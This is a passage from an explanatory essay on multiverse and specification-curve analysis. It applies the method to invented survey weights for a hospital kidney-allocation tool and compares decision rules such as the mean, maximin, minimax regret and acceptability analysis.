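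The problem is that adding near-duplicate designs can change the share in which A comes first, even though the respondents' values stay the same. Suppose a designer adds two more versions of every two-line design, changing only the labels, such as from "poor health" to "ill health". If the new versions give the same weights, each two-line design counts three times, and A comes first in 2 + 3 × 7 = 23 of 32 designs, or 72%. If the designer had copied the one-line designs instead, A would come first in 3 × 2 + 7 = 13 of 32, or 41%.

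Counting the split designs three times is equivalent to trusting them three times as much. If the hospital had a reason to trust them that much, it could openly weight the counts. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) points to existing research on weighting specifications and averaging their results. Even with weighting, 72% would be the probability that A should come first only if exactly one design were right and each design's weight were the probability that it is the right one. Equal counting implicitly relies on the same kind of assumption.

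Simonsohn and colleagues' rule against redundant specifications helps, and the hospital can apply it by asking whether anyone could sensibly defend one version of a design and reject the other. People could disagree about "earned" and "lost", but probably not about "poor health" and "ill health". Equal results don't make designs redundant, since Designs 4 and 5 both give 0.55 but differ in three of the four choices. Redundant designs also distort the averages for each option less than they distort an overall count. The average stays at 0.61 with two lines and 0.55 with one if the designer adds the same number of copies of each split design.

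According to Rohrer and colleagues, Hall and colleagues recommend treating every result as possible, even if only one specification gives it. On that reading, the weight could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.66, and either patient could come first. Extra copies don't change this conclusion, but one badly written question could. Rohrer and colleagues note that this approach makes sense only if every specification is justified, and that most people find it unattractive even then. That may be because its conclusions are so weak, since a design that stands alone counts as much as 15 that agree.

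### How sampling error widens the curve

The weights so far are what the hospital would get with unlimited respondents. With 100 people per design, or 1,600 in all, each average weight has a standard error of 0.015. This sampling error raises some weights and lowers others, which on average widens the curve.

The extra variance is roughly the square of the standard error. With 100 people per design, it is 0.015² = 0.000225, or about 12% of the true variance of 0.00185. With 25 people per design, the standard error is 0.03 and the extra variance is 0.0009, or about 49% of the true variance. (The exact extra variance is one sixteenth smaller, because the hospital measures the spread around an average that it estimates from the same answers.) To estimate the true variance, the hospital can subtract the extra variance from the variance it observes.

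Without the correction, sampling noise could look like a design effect. Suppose all 16 designs had a true weight of 0.58 and only 25 people answered each one. The observed weights would typically run from about 0.53 to about 0.63, and about ten designs would put A first and six would put B first. The result would closely resemble the curve in the table, even though the design made no difference.

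Subtracting a variance corrects the width of the curve but doesn't show which designs are on the wrong side of the switching point. With 100 people per design, seven of the 16 true weights lie within 1.5 standard errors of that point. Design 7, at 0.57, is so close to it that repeating the survey would put A first nearly half the time.

The hospital can estimate each design's weight more precisely by also using data from the other designs. If it assumes that the four choices don't interact, it can estimate their effects from all 1,600 people and use them to predict each design's weight. The standard error of each prediction is 0.015 × √(5/16), or about 0.008, because the 16 averages are used to estimate only five numbers. Four designs, rather than seven, are then within 1.5 standard errors of the line. Rohrer and colleagues suggest that multiverse analysis ultimately leads to a multilevel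 model. Such a model could relax the no-interaction assumption by moving each design's estimate only partway toward the value predicted from similar designs.

Another approach is to repeat every specification and see how much the results vary. Linde and colleagues describe a multiverse of text analyses in which Balluff and colleagues ran each specification three times with different random starting points. For one claim, about Italian parties and military interventions, even a complete tree, which fits an average to each specification's three runs, explained only 58% of the variance. The remaining 42% came from random variation between runs. Linde and colleagues conclude that the choices had almost no influence. That seems too strong, because if the choices had no effect, the tree would have explained only about a third of the variance by chance.

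### Whether the same choices matter in another sample

A hospital that finds that splitting is the most influential choice may want to warn other hospitals about it. Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, give a reason for caution. They took ten psychology projects, in each of which many laboratories had repeated the same experiment with the same protocol. The projects had 211 samples and more than 34,000 participants in total. They analyzed each laboratory's data under every combination of a list of common choices, such as which ages to include and which outliers to drop. This often produced thousands of results per laboratory.

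They summarize each laboratory's spread with an index called "underlying multiverse variability", the standard deviation of the estimates from one study. For outcomes measured in standard deviations, the median index was 0.11. In the most extreme case, the choices could change a laboratory's estimate by 1.27 standard deviations. For the kidney curve, the index is 0.043 in units of weight. The index is easy to report, but it is affected by near-duplicates and sampling error, and it doesn't show which choices matter.

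The influential choices also differed between laboratories that had followed the same protocol. In a project on whether a demanding task drains people's self-control, the choice that mattered most was how accurate participants had to be to stay in the analysis in one laboratory, and the rule for outliers in another. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues argue that sampling error alone can produce such patterns, and that researchers underestimate how often a multiverse analysis will fail to replicate in new data. Larger samples didn't reliably have smaller spreads.

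Their choices mostly concerned which participants to exclude, and the effect of an exclusion depends heavily on who happens to be in the sample. Randomly assigned wordings could have steadier effects, but the ranking of choices can still change easily, as in the kidney example. With 1,600 people, the standard error of each choice's effect is 0.0075, so splitting (0.06) and the description of waiting (0.05) clearly matter. But the standard error of the difference between the two effects is about 0.011, slightly more than the difference itself. In about one survey in six, the description of waiting would appear to matter more than splitting. With 400 people, this would happen in nearly one in three.

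### Null hypotheses for the kidney curve

Rohrer and colleagues, citing Artner, ask whether the usual null hypothesis of no effect is sensible and whether it matches how researchers will interpret the result. On the kidney curve, even the lowest weight, 0.50, is 33 standard errors above zero. A careless reader might take this high significance as evidence for the weight of 0.58.

The table compares this test with two that answer questions the hospital has. It assumes 100 people per design.

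| Null hypothesis | Result (invented) | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years have a weight of zero | Every weight is at least 33 standard errors above zero | Nothing that anyone doubted |
| The average weight across the 16 designs is 4/7 | The average of 0.58 is 2.3 standard errors above 4/7 (p = .02) | On this list of designs, the average favors A |
| The design has no effect on the weights | The variance is about ten times what chance would produce | The design matters |

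The second test compares the weights with the switching point instead of zero. The average of all 16 weights is 0.58, with a standard error of 0.015/√16, or about 0.004, so it is significantly above the switching point of 0.571. But the averages for the two kinds of design differ significantly from the switching point in opposite directions. The average for designs with one line is 0.55, four standard errors below it, and the average for those with two lines is 0.61, seven standard errors above it. The overall result therefore depends on the hospital having run equal numbers of each.

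A hospital that wants to claim A comes first under every design on the list must test the lowest weight instead of the average. The lowest weight here is nearly five standard errors below the switching point, so the claim is false.

To test for any design effect, the hospital can shuffle the design labels among all respondents, as described earlier, and recompute the variance of the 16 averages each time. Almost no shuffle would match a variance ten times the usual size, but this test can't identify which choice is responsible. To test the tie option alone, the hospital can shuffle labels only within pairs of designs that differ only in that option, such as designs 11 and 8, so that the other three choices stay fixed. The effect of 0.02 is 2.7 standard errors from zero, so it would probably be significant even though it accounts for only 5% of the variance.

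Failing to find a design effect in a small survey would be weak evidence that there is none. With 400 people, the effect of the tie option would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the hospital would usually miss it. Before reporting that the design doesn't matter, the hospital should check whether the confidence interval for each effect excludes changes large enough to reverse the ranking of the patients.

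### Critique, persuasion and inference

How much a curve has to establish depends on its purpose. Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three purposes for a multiverse: to criticize a study, to persuade readers of a conclusion, or to infer the answer to a question the researchers are unsure about.

Critique is the least demanding use of a multiverse analysis. Steegen and colleagues used one to critique Durante's study, and a patients' group could do the same with a published weight of 0.60 by showing that the hospital could easily have written a survey that gave 0.55. This would show that the hospital had too much freedom, but not that 0.55 is right. According to Rohrer and colleagues, a critique may even include analyses with different estimands, if the original researchers might plausibly have tried them.

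A curve can persuade only if its results mostly agree. Rohrer used one in a 2017 study of whether firstborns differ from their siblings in traits such as willingness to take risks. For almost every trait, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference, so it was hard to argue that she had picked a convenient analysis. The kidney results are too mixed to persuade anyone that A should come first, but all 16 designs agree that one year of life is worth at least half a year of waiting and less than a whole year. The lowest and highest weights, 0.50 and 0.66, make it worth 0.50 and 0.97 years of waiting. A hospital could be tempted to publish the curve only if it supports the weight the hospital prefers, and Rohrer and colleagues warn that researchers can report multiverses as selectively as single analyses.

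Inference is the most demanding purpose. To conclude that the public's weight is about 0.58, the hospital has to assume that the designs share an estimand, that the list is balanced, and that the designs' biases roughly cancel out. Nothing in the curve supports these assumptions. Rohrer and colleagues worry that a large number of analyses can look so thorough that readers become too certain, and that few critics will have the energy to examine hundreds of specifications one by one. Sixteen specifications are few enough to examine this way. They compare a multiverse to the textbook standard error for a percentage, which ignores dropout and measurement error and so usually understates the uncertainty. It is still a useful baseline for people who don't take it too seriously.

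In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde and colleagues suggest using a multiverse analysis to find the conditions under which a result holds, weakens or reverses, a use between critique and inference. This suits the kidney curve better than estimating a single weight. They also think researchers should include a multiverse analysis in their own studies, since one done after publication tends to look like an accusation and be treated as the final word.

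### What readers take from the curve

A committee may not read the curve as its designers intended. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to seeing one analysis or several. They asked 48 people who knew some statistics whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and which group of capuchin monkeys wins a fight. For one question, each participant saw only the analysis with the lowest or highest result of nine. For the other, they saw three or all nine analyses, arranged as a specification curve. Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses.

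The researchers measured how far people moved toward an extreme result. If someone believes a weight is 0.60, sees an estimate of 0.50 and ends up at 0.55, they have moved half the distance and score 0.5. People who saw several analyses scored 0.28 lower on average than people who saw one (uncertainty interval 0.15 to 0.41), and they ended closer to the median of the nine results. They also spent over two minutes longer on the display and found the task harder. Showing nine analyses instead of three appeared to help a little more, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure.

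This result follows partly from the setup, because the single analysis was always an extreme one. People who then also saw a middle result had good reason to move toward it. A single analysis from the middle of the set would have been a harder comparison. The researchers also treated beliefs near the median as less misleading, while acknowledging that a multiverse has no single correct answer. On the kidney curve, the median is 0.58 partly because the hospital ran equal numbers of designs with one line and with two.

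The range of values that participants considered plausible hardly widened when they saw several analyses. On average, the display changed their beliefs more than their confidence. If committee members react the same way to weights from 0.50 to 0.66, they will settle on about 0.58 and feel nearly as confident as if they had seen one survey. This is only a risk to check for, because the study was small, its participants came mainly through one university, and none of them was deciding who would get an organ.

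Some participants said they became less certain, some said they took the median, and others said they looked for the one correct analysis. One said they chose the analysis closest to their existing belief. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative variable or model. This supports showing people the alternatives, because most readers of a single survey probably won't think of splitting life-years into two lines.

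Linde and colleagues argue that a smooth density plot encourages readers to mistake how often an estimate occurs for how probable it is, and hides the choices behind the estimates. A specification curve shows those choices but becomes unreadable with many specifications, so Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only 250 of their 1,728. The hospital's sixteen designs fit in a table, which can include a column naming the patient who comes first.

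It could also test the display by asking a few committee members, after they have studied the table, what would have to change for the other patient to get the kidney. A member who answers "the weight would have to fall below 0.57" understands the switching point. One who answers that it depends mostly on whether life-years take up one line or two also understands the curve.

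## Choosing an objective when the weights disagree

A specification curve can show 16 weights side by side, but the hospital must still choose which patient gets its one kidney. The hospital could summarize the weights with a mean or median, apply a cautious rule to the whole set, count how many weights favor each patient, refer disputed cases to a person, or improve the survey until the weights agree.

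These responses are easy to compare for patients A and B, because their scores change linearly with the life-years weight w. A scores 0.20 + 0.55w and B scores 0.80 − 0.50w, so A leads by 1.05w − 0.60. A trails by 0.075 at w = 0.50, the lowest weight on the invented curve, and leads by 0.093 at w = 0.66, the highest.

### The mean and the median

The mean of the 16 weights is 0.58, which puts A ahead by 0.009, or about four months of life. Because A's lead is linear in w, the lead at the average weight equals the average of the 16 leads. A hospital that thinks each design is equally likely to be right therefore gets the highest expected score by using the mean. The median is also 0.58, and with two patients, using it amounts to a vote among the designs.

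Averaging weights is easier to justify across people than across designs. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged their 26 respondents' weights for heart transplants and show that the policy that scores highest under the average weights also has the highest average score under the respondents' own weights. Respondents arguably have a right to count equally, which is not a reason to weight survey designs equally. If one design is biased, averaging it with the others dilutes the bias without removing it.

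Zilberstein and colleagues also note that weights need a common normalization before averaging. The choice of normalization can decide who gets the kidney. Suppose the hospital had run only designs 1 and 15, with weights of 0.50 and 0.64. The average is 0.57, just below the switching point, so B comes first. Expressed as exchange rates, the same weights are 0.50 and 0.89 years of waiting per year of life. Their average is 0.69, above the switching point of 0.67 on that scale, so A comes first.

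The median mostly avoids this problem, because converting weights to exchange rates doesn't change their order. The problem can return with an even number of designs, because the median is then the average of the middle two values. But near-copies of one design can shift the median as well as the mean.

### Maximin and minimax regret

A hospital that doesn't want to treat the designs as equally likely can guard against the worst case instead. Under maximin, it finds each patient's lowest score across all the weights and picks the patient whose lowest score is highest. A's lowest score is 0.475, at a weight of 0.50, and B's is 0.470, at a weight of 0.66, so A gets the kidney by a margin of 0.005.

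Maximin is hard to defend because its result depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. The rule compares A's score under one weight with B's score under another. Suppose the designers score waiting from −1 for no wait to 0 for ten years, instead of from 0 to 1. At any given weight, both patients lose the same number of points, so A's lead doesn't change. But the lowest scores are now −0.025 for A and 0.05 for B, so B gets the kidney.

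Minimax regret avoids this by comparing the patients under the same weight. The regret of choosing a patient is how far that patient's score falls below the best available score. The hospital finds the largest regret for each patient and picks the patient for whom it is smallest:

largest regret of x = max over w of [best score at w − V(x) at w]

*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes this as protection against an adversary who may pick any utility function consistent with the system's information. The largest regret is 0.60 − 1.05 × 0.50 = 0.075 for choosing A and 1.05 × 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.093 for choosing B, so A gets the kidney again.

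Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities for the designs, and adding near-copies of a design doesn't affect it. With two patients, the choice depends only on whether the midpoint between the lowest and highest weights is above 4/7. The drawback is that the other 14 designs don't count. If the hospital ran out of money before running design 16, the highest weight would be 0.64, B's largest regret would fall to 0.072, and B would get the kidney.

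Which option has less regret also depends on the unit. A's regret of 0.075, at a weight of 0.50, equals 3.0 years of life or 1.5 years of waiting. B's regret of 0.093, at a weight of 0.66, equals 2.8 years of life or 2.7 years of waiting. B's regret is smaller in years of life because each year of life adds more to the score at the higher weight. A hospital that measured regret in years of life would therefore choose B, while one that measured it in years of waiting would choose A. The hospital should choose the unit before it sees the weights.

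### Whether the rule or the list matters more

The hospital might reject the eight designs that split life-years over two lines, on the grounds that people tend to give more weight to whatever takes up more lines. The table shows the result of applying each rule to that list and three others.

| Designs kept (all figures invented) | Range of weights | A's lead at the mean weight | Lowest score: A, B | Largest regret: A, B | Who gets the kidney |
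|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0.50–0.66 | 0.009 | 0.475, 0.470 | 0.075, 0.093 | A under all three rules |
| One line for life-years | 0.50–0.60 | −0.023 | 0.475, 0.500 | 0.075, 0.030 | B under all three |
| Two lines for life-years | 0.56–0.66 | 0.041 | 0.508, 0.470 | 0.012, 0.093 | A under all three |
| All except design 16 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.003 | 0.475, 0.480 | 0.075, 0.072 | A under the mean, B under the other two |

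In the first three rows, who gets the kidney depends on the list of designs and not on the rule. A committee with limited time for this example should use it to decide whether splitting life-years is legitimate.

This may not hold for other tools. The last row is one exception, and the rules can disagree more sharply when the weights are lopsided. If 15 designs gave 0.60 and one gave 0.50, the mean would be 0.594 and A would get the kidney. Both cautious rules would give it to B because of the one low weight. A hospital can check whether the rules agree for its own tool by filling in a table like this one.

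### Counting how often each patient wins

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis measures how often each option ranks first across the possible weights. *Using social choice theory and acceptability analysis*, a study of health systems, describes it as exploring the weights to find the valuations that make each option preferred. The analyst assigns a probability distribution to the weights, and an option's rank acceptability index is then the probability that it takes a given rank. A ranks first only if w is above 4/7.

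| Distribution of the life-years weight (invented) | How often A ranks first |
|---|---|
| Each of the 16 designs equally likely | 56% |
| Any weight from 0.50 to 0.66 equally likely | 55% |
| Any weight from 0.50 to 0.60 equally likely | 29% |
| Any weight from 0 to 1 equally likely | 43% |

According to *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013), the method was meant for situations in which decision-makers can't state their weights directly. It also produces a "central" weight for each option, which is the average of the weights that rank that option first. On the 16 designs, the central weight is 0.61 for A and 0.54 for B. A committee may find it easier to discuss which of these two weights matches its view than to discuss a percentage.

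The percentages don't determine what the hospital should do, because they depend on the distribution, and the hospital has little evidence for any of the four distributions in the table. The 56% is also not the probability that A should get the kidney, for the reasons that apply to any count of designs.

Acceptability analysis is more informative with three or more options. Suppose a third patient, H, would gain 3 years and has waited 10. The order is H, B, A for every weight below 4/7 and A, B, H for every weight above it, so B ranks second at all of these weights. The health-systems study recommends looking at lower ranks to find options like B, because one that some experts rank first may be very bad according to others, and a compromise may be better.

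Minimax regret now gives the kidney to B as well, because B's largest regret is 0.093, compared with 0.100 for A and 0.124 for H. Adding H moves the kidney from A to B even though H doesn't receive it. B ranks below at least one other patient in all 16 surveys, so choosing B would be difficult to explain to the family of a higher-ranked patient, although someone could defend it as the safe choice.

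### Referring the case to a person

The hospital could let the tool decide only when all 16 designs give the same answer. The designs value a year of life at between 0.50 and 0.97 years of waiting. When one patient would gain more years of life and the other has waited longer, the tool can divide the extra years waited by the extra years gained. Under every design, the patient who would gain more comes first if the result is below 0.50, and the patient who has waited longer comes first if it is above 0.97. A person would decide the cases in between.

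The ratio for A and B is 6/9, or 0.67, so a person decides. The ratio for the earlier pair, C and D, is 4/4, or 1, so the tool can put D first whichever design is right.

Fitted weights are also least reliable in close cases. When Zilberstein and colleagues tested their weights on new questions, about two thirds of the wrong predictions came where the two options' scores differed by less than 0.1. They then tried something similar to referring these cases to a person, but used a language model instead. The model received the respondent's earlier answers, written explanations and fitted weights, and predicted the answer whenever the scores were within 0.1. For the 13 people who had written explanations, the weights alone correctly predicted 82.3% of answers, while three versions of this arrangement predicted between 74.6% and 77.7%. The sample was small, and predicting someone's answer isn't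 the same as making a good decision, but the result is a reason to check that whoever takes over the close cases does better than the formula.

A human decision-maker also has to read some description of the patients. If the form describes B as having lost 8 years to waiting, a doctor may respond as the survey's respondents did, so the wording would still influence the decision, which would now rest on one person's response. Boerstler and colleagues found that people are least consistent on close pairs, so two doctors on call could treat identical cases differently, and they would have little time to confer because a donated kidney doesn't stay usable for long.

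It therefore seems better for a panel to decide in advance how to handle cases in the disputed range, for example by adopting a single exchange rate or a lottery. A lottery treats patients A and B equally and doesn't hide the surveys' disagreement. But it would give them the same chance even if 15 of the 16 designs favored A.

### Improving the elicitation

If the weights disagree too much to act on, the hospital can collect better answers. *RIGA* (2023) describes a standard procedure for one decision-maker. The system asks one question at a time, discards the weights that contradict the answer, and stops when the minimax regret falls below a chosen tolerance. If the regret reaches zero, the recommended option is the best one according to the person's preferences. *UCP-Networks* (2013) notes that each question burdens the person, so it has to improve the decision enough to justify asking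 it.

Zilberstein and colleagues point out that a small regret for one set of options doesn't guarantee a small regret for another. If the hospital stopped asking once it had settled A against B, it might know too little next week to rank two other patients. The researchers therefore kept asking until they had estimated each person's weights precisely enough to use with any set of options.

To narrow the gap between the weights from different designs, the hospital has to settle the design choices that cause it, such as how many lines the survey gives to life-years and how it describes waiting. Asking more questions of the same kind won't narrow the gap.

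| Choices settled (invented) | Remaining weights | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Two lines, waiting as earned credit | 0.61–0.66 | A in all 4 designs |
| Two lines, waiting as time lost | 0.56–0.61 | A in 3 of 4 |
| One line, waiting as earned credit | 0.55–0.60 | A in 2 of 4 |
| One line, waiting as time lost | 0.50–0.55 | B in all 4 |

In the two middle rows the designs still disagree, but the largest regret from choosing A is only 0.012 in one row and 0.0225 in the other. If the hospital tolerates regret of up to 0.03, it could choose A without resolving the disagreement.

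Discarding inconvenient designs would shrink the spread just as effectively, so the hospital's reasons for settling a choice shouldn't depend on the weights.

### Letting respondents reconsider

Respondents could help settle some of these choices. The hospital could show each person their weights under both descriptions of waiting, explain that one set gives the kidney to A and the other to B, and ask whether they want to change anything. Some health care groups already weight criteria twice. In *Evaluation of dialysis centres*, stakeholders divided 100 points among the criteria, held a structured debate, and then weighted the criteria again with two methods. A debate brings out people's reasons, but it may not reveal that the question itself influenced everyone.

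*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of multiverse analysis to open-ended questions and tested a tool that shows people the choices behind an answer. A language model builds a tree of decisions about how to interpret a question, what to assume and what to value. Each path leads to a different answer, and the user can go back and change any decision. Other model-based checks look for vague steps and missing options, following guidance that the researchers developed with one expert per field.

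Fifteen students took part, five each in philosophy, poetry, and judging how an AI assistant should behave. In the last group, each student picked a request that people tend to disagree about, such as one to polish an essay that calls colonization a blessing. The student ranked four sample answers and described an ideal one. They then spent about 35 minutes marking paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and reconsidered their description.

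Two of the five changed their ideal answer. Two kept their refusal but added a reason or an offer of help, and one kept the answer but added three considerations. Three became more confident, one only slightly, and the other two became less confident. One of those two said that greater clarity had lowered their confidence. In the philosophy group, one student reversed their answer about whether identical things differ from indistinguishable ones, while another remained 100% confident that people should fear death.

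The study offers encouraging evidence that people can use such a tool, but only weak evidence that the tool caused the changes. Every student used the ordinary method first and the tree second, so some might have revised their answers without the tree if they had thought for another half hour. With five people per group, three rising and two falling is not evidence of a trend. Nobody in the study set a numerical weight. A hospital that tried this would need a comparison group that spent more time on the original question.

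Falling confidence isn't necessarily a bad result. A respondent who gave 0.60 without hesitation and then noticed that another description led them to 0.55 has a good reason to be less sure. The hospital should record this drop in confidence.

Reflection can make one person's answers more consistent, but it can't make different people agree. It may also narrow the gap between designs without closing it. Suppose that before reflection the designs with "earned" average 0.605 and those with "lost" average 0.555, and that afterward the averages are 0.59 and 0.57 (invented figures). More than half of the gap has gone, but the two groups of designs still put different patients first. The description that respondents read first may keep influencing them even after they have seen both. One philosophy student worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure", and someone does still have to choose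 which alternatives respondents see. A respondent who never sees life-years on two lines can't reconsider how much the number of lines affected them.

### What to report, and how much

A full curve is worth producing when the weights decide who gets something important, several design choices are open to dispute, and their effects might be large enough to change decisions. The hospital can check whether the effects are that large before paying for many surveys. *On the Monte Carlo weights in multiple criteria decision analysis* measures how stable a first-place option is by the smallest change in the weights that would displace it. For A, at a starting weight of 0.60, that change is 0.029. Further designs are unlikely to matter if a pilot suggests that changing the wording moves the weight by 0.005, but they probably will if it suggests 0.05.

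*Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* describes a comparison of the anti-obesity drug rimonabant with a placebo that used weights from a basic online survey of the project's own team. Slightly different weights on the benefits or risks changed which of the two ranked higher.

The hospital should also rerun past cases and count the patients whose result changes, which is more informative than comparing total scores. In a simulation of US heart transplants in 2019, Zilberstein and colleagues used their elicited weights to score the results of different policies. A policy that considered only life-years reached 92% of the score possible with perfect foresight, their own policy, which used all six objectives, reached 95%, and the current US policy reached 66%. The exact weights therefore made little difference to the total score, but their policy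 gave transplants to 66.2% of socio-economically disadvantaged patients, compared with 60.8% under the life-years policy.

When only a few choices are in dispute, or the budget is small, a short sensitivity table is enough. It starts from one design and changes one element at a time.

| Design | Life-years weight (invented) | Years of waiting that a year of life is worth | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
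| Starting design | 0.60 | 0.75 | A |
| Life-years on two lines | 0.66 | 0.97 | A |
| Asks whom to refuse | 0.57 | 0.66 | B |
| Allows ties | 0.58 | 0.69 | A |
| Waiting as time lost | 0.55 | 0.61 | B |

At 100 people per design and $3 each, this costs $1,500, compared with $4,800 for all 16 designs. It shows that two ordinary wording changes can give the kidney to B. Readers can estimate the effect of combined changes only by assuming that the separate effects add up. With 100 people per design, the weights of 0.57 and 0.58 are also too close to the switching point to tell which side of it they fall on. If the weights only break ties, this table may be unnecessary, and a sentence explaining why the hospital ran one design is enough.

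With either format, the hospital should publish the items below. The entries show what it might write for the full set of 16 designs.

| Item | Entry for the kidney tool (invented) |
|---|---|
| Designs considered | The full wording of all 16, and of any that the hospital listed but couldn't afford to run |
| Designs excluded, and why | One leading question, excluded before the survey because it suggested its own answer |
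| Exchange rates | A year of life is worth 0.50 to 0.97 years of waiting, with ranges of 0 to 20 and 0 to 10 years |
| Decisions that flip | 11 of last year's 200 kidneys would have gone to someone else under at least one design, most often because of the number of lines for life-years |
| Rule for choosing | The mean weight, with a panel deciding when designs disagree, adopted before anyone saw the results |

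The fourth item may be uncomfortable to publish. B's family could learn from it that B would have received the kidney if the survey had described waiting as time lost, and they might challenge the decision. But their complaint would be legitimate, and without that item they would not know they had grounds for it.
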